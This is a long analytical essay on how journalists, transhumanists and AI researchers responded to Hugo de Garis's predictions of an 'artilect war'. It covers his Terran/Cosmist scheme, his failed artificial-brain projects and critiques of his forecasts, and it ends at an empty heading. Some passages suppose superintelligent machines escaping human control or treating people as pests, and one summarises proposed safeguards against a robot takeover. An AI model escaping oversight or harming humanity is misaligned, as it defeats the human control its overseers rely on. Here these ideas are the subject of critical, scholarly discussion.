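# How the press and researchers received Hugo de Garis's "artilect war" predictions

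## What de Garis predicted, and why people listened

Hugo de Garis, born in Sydney in 1947, is a retired computer scientist who spent about two decades trying to build artificial brains while warning that such work would lead to war. He expects that people will learn this century how to build machines vastly more intelligent than any human, disagree over whether to build them, and fight a war that kills billions. He calls such a machine an artilect, short for "artificial intellect", and the conflict the artilect war. Reporters began covering his predictions in 1997, and researchers, film-makers and religious writers have argued with him since.

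De Garis took degrees in applied mathematics and theoretical physics, tutored students in Cambridge and worked with computers in industry before returning to university at 40 for a doctorate in artificial intelligence in Brussels. From 1993 he worked at ATR, a research laboratory in Kyoto, where he headed the Brain Builder Group. He moved to Starlab, a laboratory in Brussels, in 2000 and to Utah State University in 2001. From 2006 until he retired in late 2010, he was a professor in China, at Wuhan and Xiamen universities.

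The warning is older than any of those posts. *What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis, 1989), an article in AI Magazine, already used the word "artilect". In it, de Garis forecast that computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has real ones within one human generation, and that researchers would know how to use them within two. He wrote that the question of which species should dominate the planet would then probably become the main issue in world politics, and he called for a world conference on the subject. The *Artilect* entry in World Wide Words, an online guide to new English words, credits him with apparently coining the term and quotes two British newspapers that used it in late 1999. By then he was working on a book, which he circulated as a draft in 2001 and published in 2005.

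### From Moore's law to war

De Garis made the forecast most compactly in *The Artilect War* (2008), a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. He starts with hardware. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled every year or two since 1965. If that went on until about 2020, he reasoned, engineers would store one bit of information on one atom, and a handheld object would hold a trillion trillion bits (10²⁴). An atom can switch state in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ of a second), so he estimates that the object would process roughly 10⁴⁰ bits a second. He estimates the human brain's rate by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections each and 10 signals a second, which gives 10¹⁶ signals a second. By these figures, the handheld machine would be 10²⁴ times as fast as a brain, and a machine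 the size of an asteroid, at 10⁵² bits a second, would be 10³⁶ times as fast.

De Garis grants that speed is not intelligence. He expects molecule-sized robots to show neuroscientists how brain circuits work, after which engineers will copy the principles. In his book draft *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) also argues that since evolution built intelligent, conscious creatures out of ordinary molecules, such creatures can be built, and science will sooner or later do the same. This is a fair argument that artilects are possible, but it is little help in predicting when they will arrive. 2020 passed with no commercial memory anywhere near one bit per atom.

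In the political half of his forecast, de Garis predicts that household robots will improve every year, and that their owners will notice the gap in intelligence closing and start to ask whether someone should limit how intelligent robots become. He calls this the question of species dominance, and he expects it to divide people this century as the ownership of capital did in the last.

In de Garis's scheme, Cosmists want artilects built even at the risk of human extinction. They consider an eighty-year human life puny compared with the cosmos, and they see building gods as a religion fit for scientists. They also expect help from industry and from the defence ministries of the United States and China, since neither country can risk letting the other get ahead. Terrans want to stop the work, by force if necessary. Their main argument is that an artilect might come to see people as pests.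 De Garis thinks nobody could rule this out beforehand, because engineers will have to evolve such machines by trial and selection, and the machines will be too complex for anyone to predict their behaviour from their structure.

Cyborgists, called "Cyborgs" in the 2008 paper, want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains. Some of them think this would end the dispute, since everyone could convert. De Garis considered the idea naive in 2001 and later argued about it with transhumanists, who favour using technology to extend human abilities and lifespan. He objected that it works only if all of humanity converts at the same rate. A grain of suitably engineered matter could have trillions of times the brain's computing power, so Terrans would see a converted neighbour as an artilect in human disguise, harder to recognise than other artilects.

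In de Garis's account, both sides believe the stakes justify killing. Terrans weigh a few million dead Cosmists against the survival of billions of people. Cosmists, according to the 2001 draft, value one artilect at a trillion trillion humans, so even a billion deaths seem small to them. Terrans have to strike before artilects or advanced cyborgs exist, because afterwards they would lose, and Cosmists can foresee this and arm themselves. De Garis expects the two sides to form political parties first, followed by the assassination of company heads and arson at robot factories. Terrans then seize the world government that he thinks likely by mid-century and begin a purge. The Cosmists fight back, and war begins some time late in the century. The 2001 draft has a more exotic version, in which Cosmists posing as asteroid miners build artilects in secret and hold off the Earth with new weapons.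 He offered that version as a sample scenario and told readers to invent a better one.

All of this assumes that machine intelligence will rise slowly. In 2001 de Garis conceded that if machines could easily reach the singularity, the supposed point at which they pass human intelligence and change becomes very fast, they might escape human control in seconds and the whole debate would become irrelevant. Such a fast rise would prevent the war, but the machines would still be dangerous. De Garis doubted that this would happen within fifty years or so, since science would have to decipher the brain piece by piece.

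De Garis's confidence also varies, so he can sound more or less certain depending on which passage is quoted. In the abstract of the 2008 paper, he writes that the war "will" kill billions. A few pages later, he writes that the issue "may" lead to such a war, and then that the war is "likely". In the introduction to the 2001 draft, he calls it "almost certain", but he opens the chapter on the war by calling his ideas tentative.

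### The gigadeath figure

Gigadeath is his word for a death toll in the billions. De Garis gets there by plotting the dead of past major wars and extending the line: 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War, 50 to 100 million in the Second. He gives no formula, but the sum is easy to do. Between 1815 and 1945 the toll grew by a factor of somewhere between 50 and 100. Applying the same growth to the next 130 years gives, for 2075:

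- low case: 50 million × 50 = 2.5 billion
- high case: 100 million × 100 = 10 billion

So "billions" follows from his points. But the high estimate exceeds the number of people now alive, which suggests that the trend must slow at some point. He also uses only three points, all wars that fit the trend. Adding the Taiping Rebellion in China (1850–64), for which estimates commonly start at about 20 million dead, would flatten the line between the Napoleonic Wars and the First World War, and no war since 1945 has come near the toll of the Second World War.

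The larger problem is that the extrapolation estimates how many people a major war would kill, but not how likely one is. De Garis himself defines gigadeath as the characteristic toll of any major war late in this century, so the same estimate would apply to a war over territory or water. His prediction that people will fight over artilects depends entirely on his story about Terrans and Cosmists, and the graph provides no evidence for that story.

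### The audience votes

De Garis's closest thing to evidence for the story is a show of hands. At the end of his talks, he usually asked whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might decide to wipe humanity out. He reports that audiences split about 50/50, sometimes 60/40 one way or the other. He had expected about one person in ten to be a Cosmist, and he concluded that such an even split would make the conflict more bitter.

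The votes do suggest that a good share of the people who came to hear de Garis would give the Cosmist answer, at least in a lecture hall. But he supplies no counts, dates or places. The audiences had chosen to attend a talk on godlike machines, had just listened to a speaker who finds such machines magnificent, and were offered only two answers. Raising a hand committed them to nothing, and the question was about building artilects, not killing people over them. De Garis adds that most people, himself included, are highly ambivalent, and ambivalent people seem unlikely to go to war over the question.

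De Garis also did not expect the even split to last. In the 2001 draft he wrote that "when push really comes to shove" most people would side with the Terrans, because fear would win, and that every country would most probably end up with Terran policies. The Cosmists in that version are a hunted minority, whereas the lecture-hall votes seem to foreshadow a war between two halves of humanity.

### The brain and the kitten

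In the early 1990s a typical artificial neural network had tens or hundreds of simulated neurons. In 1993 de Garis announced that he would build a brain with a billion of them by 2001, and people laughed. *An artificial brain* (de Garis and Korkin, 2001) describes his method, which was to breed small networks. The process starts with about a hundred random strings of bits, each of which determines how one network grows. The machine tests every network on a task, discards the poor ones, copies the good ones with random changes, and repeats this for hundreds of generations.

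Ordinary computers were too slow for this, so de Garis proposed to run it on chips that can be rewired by loading a string of bits. Michael Korkin's Colorado company, Genobyte, built the CAM-Brain Machine from 72 of these chips. It could evolve a module of about a thousand neurons in roughly a second. Human "brain architects" would decide what each module should do and connect tens of thousands of modules in memory.

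The brain needed something to control, and the group settled on a robot kitten, Robokoneko. The promised dates slid:

- De Garis, in *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, the abstract of a 1997 seminar, expected the machine, the kitten and a design for a 10,000-module brain by the end of that year, and the billion neurons by 2001.
- By December 1997, according to an update reposted as *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*, completion of the kitten had moved to April 1999.
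- De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, in a report from ATR, promised a first brain in 1999, now with up to 40 million neurons.
- Bashor (1999), in *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware*, reported in January of that year that the kitten should be running about "within a couple of years". De Garis told him that he would count it a success if it kept an average person amused for half an hour.
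- In February 2001 de Garis and Korkin still put it about two years away.

In the middle of this slide, a student, McLennan (1999), looked closely at the project in *Building Artificial Brains*, a paper for Douglas Hofstadter's course "AI Hope and Hype". He noted that the kitten existed only in simulation, and that the group had evolved its movements only for a crude block model. He also pointed out that the group considered a single module too complex for people to design, yet expected people to design the connections among 32,000 modules. McLennan still thought the group was not far behind schedule and gave it the benefit of the doubt.

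ATR received its machine in 1999, and by mid-2000 Korkin had fixed enough of its faults to allow real experiments. Its final capacity was about 75 million neurons, which earned it a place in the *Guinness Book of World Records* and which de Garis defended in 2001 as "only one order of magnitude off". But that was how many neurons the memory could hold if someone evolved and connected 64,000 modules, which nobody had done. De Garis's team was still evolving modules one at a time, and some would not evolve at all. The kitten never got beyond software. *Genobyte's brain thinks for itself*, a profile of Korkin's company, describes him showing a virtual cat walking on a laptop. De Garis admitted that he had no artificial brain to show and that journalists were losing patience.

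The money then ran out at ATR. By de Garis's account, about two thirds of the hundred or so researchers in his division, including him, had to leave at the end of 1999, and the laboratory closed in February 2001. Starlab had bought its own machine for half a million dollars. In de Garis's version of what followed, which Broderick (2002) reposted in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, the machine kept cutting the power in an old building, the chief executive did not pay for it in full, and its designer switched it off over the internet. Starlab went bankrupt in mid-2001. De Garis had put $100,000 of his own money into the company and had seen the machine running for about a month.

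He tried again in China with a budget of 10.5 million yuan and a team of about twenty. *The China-Brain Project*, his paper with Zhou and colleagues, describes a plan to have tens of thousands of modules controlling a two-legged robot by the end of 2011. After six months the team had networks that could recognise a face from a small set of photographs, and a shoe detector that rejected faces about 95% of the time. De Garis retired a year before the project was due to finish.

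Critics later held this record against him, with some justice. It gives strong reason to doubt his estimates of how long things take, but less reason to doubt his forecast of war, because he always expected other people to build the artilects after his death.

### Builder and alarmist

When reporters met de Garis in the late 1990s, he was the head of a laboratory and said he feared the consequences of his own work. He wrote that he hoped his standing as a professional brain builder would help him raise the alarm. In the 1980s he had campaigned for men's liberation in the European media, using a vocabulary he invented and making, he says, more than 150 appearances. He credited that campaign with teaching him how to push an ideology. His group also chose the kitten partly to attract the media, which McLennan says it freely admitted.

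In 2001 de Garis wrote that he was publicly a Terran but privately a Cosmist. He had presented both cases for about ten years without choosing a side, until friends called him a hypocrite. He then decided that never building artilects would be a cosmic tragedy, comparable to life on Earth stopping at bacteria and never producing Einstein or Beethoven. Yet he wanted the public to have the chance to stop people like him. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and the thought that history might call him the "father of gigadeath" horrified him.

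De Garis kept working, arguing that human-level machines were decades away and that robots would do a lot of good in the meantime. He thought the decision could wait but the debate should start early. This position is coherent as long as progress is slow, an assumption his war prediction also depends on. His warning also served his interests, because saying that brain building will produce gods promotes brain building, and he was hoping for national projects worth billions of dollars and a Hollywood film.

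De Garis spent about a year trying to persuade the philosopher Peter Singer to write a book on "artilect ethics". Singer replied that he was unsure where to place de Garis's ideas between "total flake" and "genius ahead of his time".

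## The first press profiles and the first replies, 1996 to 2006

De Garis published his warning twice before the press covered it, the second time in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), a paper for a philosophy journal. When reporters began writing about him in 1997, some transhumanists were already following his work, but they were interested in his artificial brain project rather than his warning.

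In November 1996, the Australian writer Damien Broderick posted *de Garis brain project* to the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people who expected technology to transform human life. It quoted a paragraph from de Garis's website, which said that he already had 10 million artificial neurons and expected to reach a billion on time, by 2001. Thirteen months later, Broderick checked whether de Garis was keeping to his schedule and posted another extract, *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*. De Garis had added new dates for the robot kitten and a scheme for a Japanese national project, in which 2,000 "evolutionary engineers" would build a brain of ten million modules by 2005. He still reported 10 million neurons and still expected to reach a billion on time. Broderick posted this without comment, and neither extract mentions a war.

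De Garis's war prediction reached the list through his August 1997 interview with Wired magazine. The programmer Hal Finney summarised the interview on 28 August in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997). In this version, the Cosmists leave a Terran-dominated Earth for space to build their artilects. The Terrans follow to destroy them, so the Cosmists must develop weapons as fast as they can. This story resembles the one about asteroid miners in de Garis's 2001 book draft.

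Finney compared it with the ideas of Hans Moravec, a roboticist who also expected intelligent machines to move into space. Moravec thought a period of stability would follow, because the machines would leave the Earth alone while their skills matured. De Garis expected violence in the same period. Finney did not spell out that Moravec's machines already exist when the calm begins, whereas de Garis's Cosmists leave to build theirs, so the Terrans can still try to prevent their construction.

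De Garis was then working on a "milli-brain" of a million neurons, a thousandth of what he had promised for 2001. Finney ended by remarking that de Garis had "a ways to go before his machines take over", which was true, although de Garis never expected his own machines to do so.

### What the newspapers and magazines took

On 1 August 1999, the New York Times Magazine quoted de Garis as saying, "Humans should not stand in the way of a higher form of evolution." Wikipedia's *Hugo de Garis* still carried the quotation in 2006. He went on to call the machines godlike and their creation human destiny. These lines present only the Cosmist case, and a reader who saw nothing else would not guess that de Garis feared a war over the same machines. They also make no factual claims that could be checked.

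A year later he told the Discovery Channel that he was glad to be alive now, because he would die peacefully in his bed, but added, "I truly fear for my grandchildren". De Garis reprinted this line in his 2008 conference paper, in a section headed "Quote and Publicity". He had always described himself as torn, so this remark and the earlier one may both have been sincere, though each works as a quotation only when the other is left out.

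Times Higher Education, a British weekly for universities, published an article by de Garis himself around the end of 1999. Nearly the whole article is about evolving circuits, an idea he dates to the summer of 1992, and about the robot kitten, which he promises will be "very entertaining". He turns to artilects in the last paragraph, and in the last sentence he asks whether humanity should build brains that may one day exterminate it. He doesn't mention Terrans, Cosmists or a war, so academic readers got his credentials and his most alarming question without the argument that connects them. Because he was the only author, no interviewer asked him how much progress he had made on the kitten.

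*Human Nature on Trial* (2006), a column on bioethics in the April issue of Christianity Today, opens with the assassinations, the war and the word "gigadeath". The columnist grants that de Garis's book reads like the premise of a summer blockbuster and "may or may not be science fiction". The only reason the columnist gives for taking him seriously is that he is a professor who runs an artificial brain project. The column then directs readers to de Garis's website to see what "some of the boosters of transhumanism" expect, and moves on to a German recall of a bathroom cleaning spray and to stem cells.

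The columnist also quotes de Garis as promising to show that "it is not science fiction" and that strong reasons compel humanity "to believe". In the 2001 draft of the book, de Garis ends the sentence with "in these astronomically large numbers", referring to computing capacities. The column omits those words and places the quotation directly after the gigadeath war, so a claim about hardware reads as a claim that the war is coming. The columnist then describes de Garis's scenario as one in which scientists give humans superhuman powers. Cyborgists want this, but de Garis was mostly writing about machines that would replace people. He had found few supporters among transhumanists, as the Extropians had made plain six years before.

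### The Discovery film and the Extropians' verdict

In the spring of 2000, de Garis spent three weeks filming a ten-minute segment with the Discovery Channel. He listed the locations on his website: a First World War cemetery at Ypres; Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had used an early electronic computer; and some "utterly bleak" mountains in Spain. He expected several hundred million viewers, but could not tell whether they would find his message too fantastical or respond with intense interest.

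Bryan Moss came across the film while flicking through satellite channels at two in the morning and described it to the Extropians in *Hugo de Garis* (2000). In Moss's account, de Garis said that people often asked if he was some sort of Frankenstein, and that he thought he was. Between shots of the bomb, human skulls and a ruined world, de Garis stood looking serious beside his machine and said that AI could be more destructive than nuclear weapons. Moss jokingly blamed Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had argued in *Wired* that spring for giving up some lines of research as too dangerous.

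Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute that year to work on safe AI, replied within the hour that de Garis had been doing this long before Joy. Yudkowsky (2000) thought that both men enjoyed "acting concerned" in front of cameras. He saw no sign that either cared about preventing the catastrophes he foresaw, and he found their projections so unrealistic that they seemed chosen for dramatic effect. This criticism is hard to dispute as a judgement of the film, but it goes too far as a judgement of de Garis, who had been writing about the subject since 1989, when no one was filming him. Yudkowsky had a stronger case about remedies, because de Garis proposed little beyond a public debate.

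Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, had a more specific complaint, which survives in Brian Atkins's reply to him, *Re: Hugo de Garis* (Atkins, 2000). Sandberg thought de Garis was exaggerating and might be making the conflict worse by drawing up its two sides in advance "in a very cartoonish manner". He still credited de Garis with trying to think ahead about what AI would do to philosophy and ideology, and wished for a more reasoned debate. Atkins, another founder of the Singularity Institute, doubted that anyone could debate an unknowable outcome. He suggested asking how much of the risk people could manage, how the remaining risk compared with the risk of never developing AI, and who should develop it first. These questions allow answers of degree, unlike the yes-or-no vote that de Garis put to his audiences.

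Moss thought Sandberg too generous. In a second post (2000), he argued that a story about a war does not address the philosophical questions. He divided the supposed threat of AI into two parts: that the intelligence is artificial, and that it may be far more capable than people are. He considered objecting to the first needless discrimination. On the second, he asked when another person's greater ability is ever a legitimate reason to feel threatened. He suggested that it might be when resources are scarce, but added that even then the more capable party might use them better.

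The comparison with another person is the weak point here, because de Garis worried about a much larger gap than any between people. His own comparison was with a mosquito. In the 2001 draft, he points out that a mosquito is more intricate than anything engineers could build, and that people swat it anyway.

### The "first shot" in Zurich

De Garis had already given an example of what Sandberg meant. On 22 March 2000 he debated Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, in Zurich. Warwick was at least as pessimistic about intelligent machines as de Garis. In *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), an article for Times Higher Education, he had written that the human reign on Earth would soon end and that people were hastening its end.

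By de Garis's account, which Wikipedia quotes, he asked Warwick "just out of curiosity" whether he was a Terran or a Cosmist. Warwick said he was against building artilects. De Garis felt a shiver go up his spine and thought of a biography of Lenin he had read in his twenties, in which an intellectual difference between the Bolsheviks and the Mensheviks ends in civil war in Russia. He then announced on his website that he had fired the first shot in a gigadeath artilect war. In the announcement, he put "Cosmist" in brackets after his own name and "Terran" after Warwick's.

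The Russian comparison does not work well even as history, because the quarrel de Garis had in mind, between Bolsheviks and Mensheviks, did not produce the two sides that later fought. The Bolsheviks fought the civil war mainly against White armies led by former tsarist officers, and the Menshevik party refused to join those armies.

The label did not fit Warwick either. He had a chip implanted in his arm in 1998 and later connected his nervous system to a computer, which is about as close to Cyborgism as anyone had come. By 2006 Wikipedia's editors were using de Garis's scheme to classify people who had never adopted it, and they contradicted themselves about Warwick. They listed him and Joy as Terrans, but two paragraphs later wrote that Warwick "is really not a Terran at all" and belonged with the "Cyborgians". They also wrote that the war might be said to have begun in Zurich, and named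 Joy, Kurzweil, Moravec and the physicist Roger Penrose among those who had taken positions in it.

Warwick's answer shows how little de Garis could learn from the question. Warwick could oppose artilects and still want to merge with machines, and he saw nothing in this to fight over. De Garis nevertheless inferred a civil war from this one-sentence answer to a single question.

### Researchers answer

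Most AI researchers who replied in these years responded to de Garis, Warwick and Moravec as a group. Like journalists, they tended to treat the three alike, as scientists who thought robots would take over.

The bluntest reply came from Chris Malcolm, a robotics researcher at the University of Edinburgh. He set up a web page, *Why robots won't rule the world*, to collect arguments against the idea that robots or other superintelligent machines will displace humans as the dominant form of life. He had seen such claims spread through television, radio, newspapers in many countries and magazines such as Scientific American. He was surprised that so many well-educated people took them seriously, so he thought it worth explaining why they were silly. Malcolm disputed the premise de Garis shared with the others, that machines could come to dominate. If he is right, Terrans have nothing to fear,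 but a war would require only that enough people believe otherwise, and by his own account many already did.

Others worried about the field's reputation. In *Cyborg off his Christmas tree* (2000), Simon Colton and the committee of Britain's largest AI society complained that they could not win, because Penrose was telling the public that computers would never be intelligent while Warwick was telling it that robots would soon be intelligent enough to take over. They called both men "computologers", who draw on computer science to predict the future as astrologers draw on astronomy. The term fits de Garis better than either of them, since he extrapolated from chip sizes to the death toll of a future war.

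In *How To Avoid A Robot Takeover* (2000), dated six days after the Zurich debate, Blay Whitby of the University of Sussex argues that a takeover is possible but neither inevitable nor probable. He approaches the problem as crime prevention, in which people deny the machines the motive, the means and the opportunity. They can build in failsafes, have systems check one another, program in ethical rules and keep humans as the final judges of decisions. He admits that none of this is infallible, so he also wants to limit how widely intelligent machines spread and to scrutinise any government order that obliges citizens to use them. He adds, a little mischievously, that one of the best ways to make sure technology is always with you is to have it implanted, as Warwick did. Whitby congratulates Warwick, de Garis and Moravec on starting a public debate and suggests that it is time for "a little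 more reason".

This answers Warwick better than it answers de Garis. Safeguards like Whitby's lower the risk from machines, but de Garis's war is between people and breaks out before any machine has taken over. The Terrans start it because no safeguard can eliminate the risk. To prevent the war, the safeguards would have to satisfy the most frightened people as well as work. Whitby believes governments and engineers will make sensible choices, and if they do, few people may be that frightened. He gives no particular reason for expecting this beyond his confidence in those in power.

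Ben Goertzel, an American researcher who was trying to build a general-purpose AI of his own, engaged with the war prediction itself. He wrote a profile, *Hugo de Garis*, in about 2001, after a colleague asked him whether de Garis was "truly insane or not".

Goertzel admired the machine, which he wrote ran as fast as 10,000 Pentium III computers on the one task it was built for. Genobyte had built four, priced at $400,000 each, and could build only a few more to the same design because the manufacturer had stopped making one of the chips. But he also identified a limitation more important than the machine's speed, which was that someone has to specify exactly what a network should output for each input before it can be evolved. That is possible for a simple recognition task, but Goertzel doubted that anyone could do it for something like learning to deal with other minds, where no list of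 right outputs exists. He expected the design to need substantial changes before it could serve in a complete AI system. Critics whom Wikipedia summarised in 2006 made a similar point more harshly, arguing that de Garis treated complexity itself as the breakthrough when the hard part was making it useful.

Goertzel found de Garis more contradictory than Joy or Jaron Lanier, the virtual reality pioneer. Both men had criticised technology while continuing to work on it, but they were not working on the AI, nanotechnology or genetic engineering they warned about.

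He found the politics "much less convincing" than the science. He doubted there would be another world war, and if there were, he expected people to fight it over religion, money and national pride rather than directly over artilects. Yet he called the dilemma "real and inescapable". He predicted that the argument between AI's boosters and its detractors would be a huge part of public discussion over the next century, though messier than de Garis imagined and mixed up with more familiar conflicts.

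This is the most useful of the early replies because Goertzel separates two predictions that de Garis always made together. People may argue about AI for decades without dividing into two armies. De Garis has a partial answer in his account of the arms race, in which national rivalry keeps China and the United States building AI. A war between states over who leads in AI would be about both national pride and artilects, so Goertzel's distinction would be hard to apply to it. But it would not be a war of Terrans against Cosmists. Goertzel was not hostile to de Garis. He ended by wishing for more mad scientists like him, and by 2006 de Garis had joined Goertzel's company, Novamente.

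### Two films and the middle way

Ken Gumbs interviewed de Garis, Warwick, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (then of the World Transhumanist Association) and the theologian Anne Foerst for his documentary *Building Gods* (2006). Gumbs asks what life, intelligence and a soul are, how society will cope with the difference between those who become cyborgs and those who do not, and what use superintelligent machines would have for humans. He spends little time on when machines might surpass people.

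The Toronto Transhumanist Association showed an 80-minute rough cut that October to some 20 to 25 people, most of them secularists and humanists. The moderator wrote in *TTA screening of "Building Gods"* (2006) that most of the audience had never heard of Kurzweil, Moravec, Bostrom, Warwick or de Garis. Afterwards they discussed friendly AI, consciousness, copying minds into computers, and how an advanced intellect might treat humans who had not been enhanced. The audience was small and the moderator's list of topics is short, but the list does not include a war between humans, even though the audience had just watched de Garis.

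An unsigned review on the film's page at CosmoLearning, a website that collects documentaries, notes de Garis's concession that humans and machines may evolve and merge, which would avoid the split. He calls the people who take this route "cyborgians", and the reviewer thought he "seemed embarrassed to have to say it". The reviewer supposed that a middle way would ruin de Garis's action-film vision of the future.

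The embarrassment is one viewer's impression, but de Garis's changing count of the camps shows that the difficulty is real. At the start of the 2001 draft, he has humanity splitting into two groups. In his 2008 paper, it splits into three in the abstract and "two (arguably three)" in the introduction. A two-sided war is much easier to predict when people fall into two camps than when they are spread out between natural humans and machines, with most somewhere in the middle.

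De Garis replied that the middle position would not last, because people would not all convert at the same rate. In the 2008 paper he adds that Terrans will be horrified at the thought of their children becoming alien to them, and will count Cyborgists as Cosmists. More cyborgs in daily life would therefore alarm the Terrans sooner and bring their first strike closer.

Part of this reply is persuasive. Merging does nothing for people who refuse to merge, and they might well fear neighbours who had become far more intelligent than they were. But the reply depends on Terrans being able to see a line between humans and cyborgs and agree on it. If people enhance themselves in small steps, starting with medical implants that hardly anyone opposes, many Terrans will have implants of their own, or a cyborg in the family, before anyone is advanced enough to be feared. Warwick is also an awkward case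 for de Garis, who had announced him as the first Terran, although the rule in the 2008 paper would make him one of the Terrans' enemies.

On 24 October 2006, a few days after the Toronto screening, BBC Two broadcast *Human version 2.0* (2006), a fifty-minute film in its science series Horizon. Much of it covered laboratory work: a rat that researchers steered by computer, a monkey whose brain signals they were trying to use to move a mechanical arm, and a paralysed teenager, Eric Ramsey, whose thoughts they hoped to turn into speech. The producers framed this work with a disagreement between de Garis and Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who was the best-known advocate of the singularity. Kurzweil's website had earlier published de Garis's article *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001). In the film, Kurzweil played the optimist and de Garis the pessimist, who slapped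 his forearm to show how artilects might deal with humans.

*BBC abandons science* (2006), a review on the technology news site The Register, accused Horizon of finding "four cranks" and letting Kurzweil's claims go unchallenged, although he sold pills that were supposed to keep his followers alive until the singularity. The reviewer would have preferred to hear from Penrose or the philosopher Mary Midgley. The review is heavily abusive, but its complaint about balance is fair. Penrose doubts that computation alone can produce a mind, so he would have questioned a premise that de Garis and Kurzweil shared. They disagreed only about whether the result would be good.

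The film also covered the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three Americans between 1978 and 1995 in a campaign against industrial society. Of anyone known in these years, he came closest to being a violent Terran. De Garis expects the conflict to begin with assassinations, and Kaczynski's attacks make that step somewhat plausible, but Kaczynski acted alone and no movement formed behind him.

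The BBC's listing for *Human v2.0* describes the danger that ultra-intelligent machines will destroy the human race. According to the listing, scientists predict that computers will match the brain in 2029, and both sides agree that this moment "is inevitable". De Garis had not called it inevitable. In the article on Kurzweil's site, he expected machines to surpass people this century "if humanity chooses to allow it". His forecast of war depends on that condition, because the Terrans go to war believing they can still stop the machines.

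## Argument inside the transhumanist and AGI communities, 2007 to 2014

At the start of this period, de Garis was a colleague of the people trying to build AGI. Goertzel, who had doubted the war in a profile from about 2001, helped to organise the conference where de Garis presented his 2008 paper. The two later edited a special issue on artificial brains for an academic journal. By August 2012 de Garis was announcing that he had fallen out with the transhumanists.

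### Xiamen and *Singularity or Bust*

In the summer of 2009 Goertzel spent four weeks in China, where he organised a summer school on AGI and worked with the Artificial Brain Lab of his friend de Garis at Xiamen University. In *Will China Build AGI First?*, Goertzel (2009) wrote that he went partly to check "Hugo's stories" about the country's great potential for AGI research. He learned that the answer to almost any nontrivial question about China was some complicated form of "maybe" or "sort of".

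Raj Dye, a film-maker and former AI programmer, followed the two men around Hong Kong and Xiamen that summer for a 45-minute documentary, *Singularity or Bust*. It won a best documentary award at the 2013 LA Cinema Festival of Hollywood and was released free online that November. Danaylov (2013), in *Singularity or Bust*, a post on his site Singularity Weblog, published the film's publicity text, with its phrase "perhaps the most philosophical three-foot-tall humanoid robot ever". The robot was a Nao, a commercial model a little under two feet tall, and the team in Xiamen was trying to get it to hold a conversation.

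A viewer summarised the film in *"Singularity or Bust" full documentary*, a post on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had founded. According to the summary, de Garis considers the worst outcome the most probable and is glad he will be dead before the war. Goertzel says that he works on AI because it feels natural to him, that he wants to go beyond the human condition, and that he has cared less about immortality since he had children. He also thinks people can accurately predict the events leading up to the singularity, but nothing after it. De Garis's war begins before artilects exist, so Goertzel cannot dismiss it as unknowable, as Atkins had tended to do in 2000, and has to disagree with de Garis about politics instead.

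According to the closing captions, de Garis's lab has been dismantled and the Chinese government is reconsidering whether home robots will be profitable. This was also a small setback for his forecast, because he expects household robots that improve every year to start the quarrel.

The LessWrong viewer could not tell whom the film was for, since newcomers would learn little about AI from it and people who knew the subject would find few new insights. To the viewer, the robot looked like not much more than "a cleverbot with legs", a reference to Cleverbot, a chatbot that reuses what people have typed to it. In *The film "Machine of Human Dreams"*, Goertzel (2016) found Dye's style "a bit home-movie-ish at times" but liked the film very much. On his website, he describes it as a film about his approach to AI and his work with de Garis.

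In February 2014 the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank with close ties to transhumanism, reposted an extract in which de Garis describes the artilect war. The extract did not include the view of Goertzel, who had worked with de Garis and wanted much the same machines but did not expect a war.

### Two kinds of Cosmist

De Garis explained his disagreement with Goertzel in an interview with H+ Magazine, a transhumanist publication, around the time he retired in 2010. He said they shared essentially the same vision, that humanity's destiny is to be the stepping-stone to artilects, but differed on politics. Goertzel was optimistic that artilects would arrive peacefully, while de Garis expected their rise to be extremely violent.

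The interviewer had asked de Garis about Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), but the two men meant different things by "Cosmist". De Garis used it for anyone who wants artilects built despite the risk, whatever else they believe. Goertzel's Cosmism is a general philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the cosmos. His manifesto includes a list of convictions that begins with humans merging with technology, drafted mostly by the Italian transhumanist Giulio Prisco. In *Minimalist, Open, Extensible Cosmism*, Prisco (2015) went further and called his outlook essentially equivalent to religion. He imagines post-biological humans spreading to the stars, and intelligent life resurrecting the dead and turning love and compassion into fundamental forces of the universe.

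Goertzel and Prisco hope that humans will come along rather than be left behind like a stepping-stone. In de Garis's scheme, someone with that hope is at least as much a Cyborgist as a Cosmist. De Garis therefore overstated how far he and Goertzel agreed. Their different goals also explain some of their political differences, because fewer people have a reason to fight if everyone can join. De Garis replied, as he did to all proposals for merging, that people would not convert at the same rate.

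Readers of LessWrong discussed the interview under a post of 1 November 2010 about what the Singularity Institute should publish. One quoted de Garis's answer about Goertzel and asked whether an artilect war could be avoided. Another replied that de Garis first had to justify the claim, which sounded more like storytelling than forecasting. The first reader, who had not read the book, suspected that the objection was reasonable.

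Another commenter called the idea silly, arguing that Luddites had never had much power and were not usually warlike. The commenter instead expected a growing green movement, more protests against genetic modification and demands to tax people who got rich from technology. The commenter also thought de Garis had made a fuss about the end of the world to attract attention and funding for his machines, and that the Singularity Institute was now doing the same. De Garis had certainly wanted the money, but he kept making the prediction after he retired and no longer had a laboratory to fund.

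The reader who had started the discussion made the best argument for war. This reader suggested that many sane people might see a secret decision to launch a rapidly self-improving AI as grounds for war, and asked what an Israeli prime minister would do on learning that an Iranian project was likely to succeed within two months.

This scenario is more plausible than de Garis's in one respect, because it needs only one frightened government rather than mass movements of Terrans and Cosmists. It also has precedents. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, but neither raid led to a wider war, let alone billions of deaths. The scenario also depends on a machine that improves very fast, which de Garis thought unlikely for decades. And a government that wanted such a machine for itself could still attack a rival's, which would be an arms race turning violent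 rather than a war involving Terrans.

### The forecast as scripture

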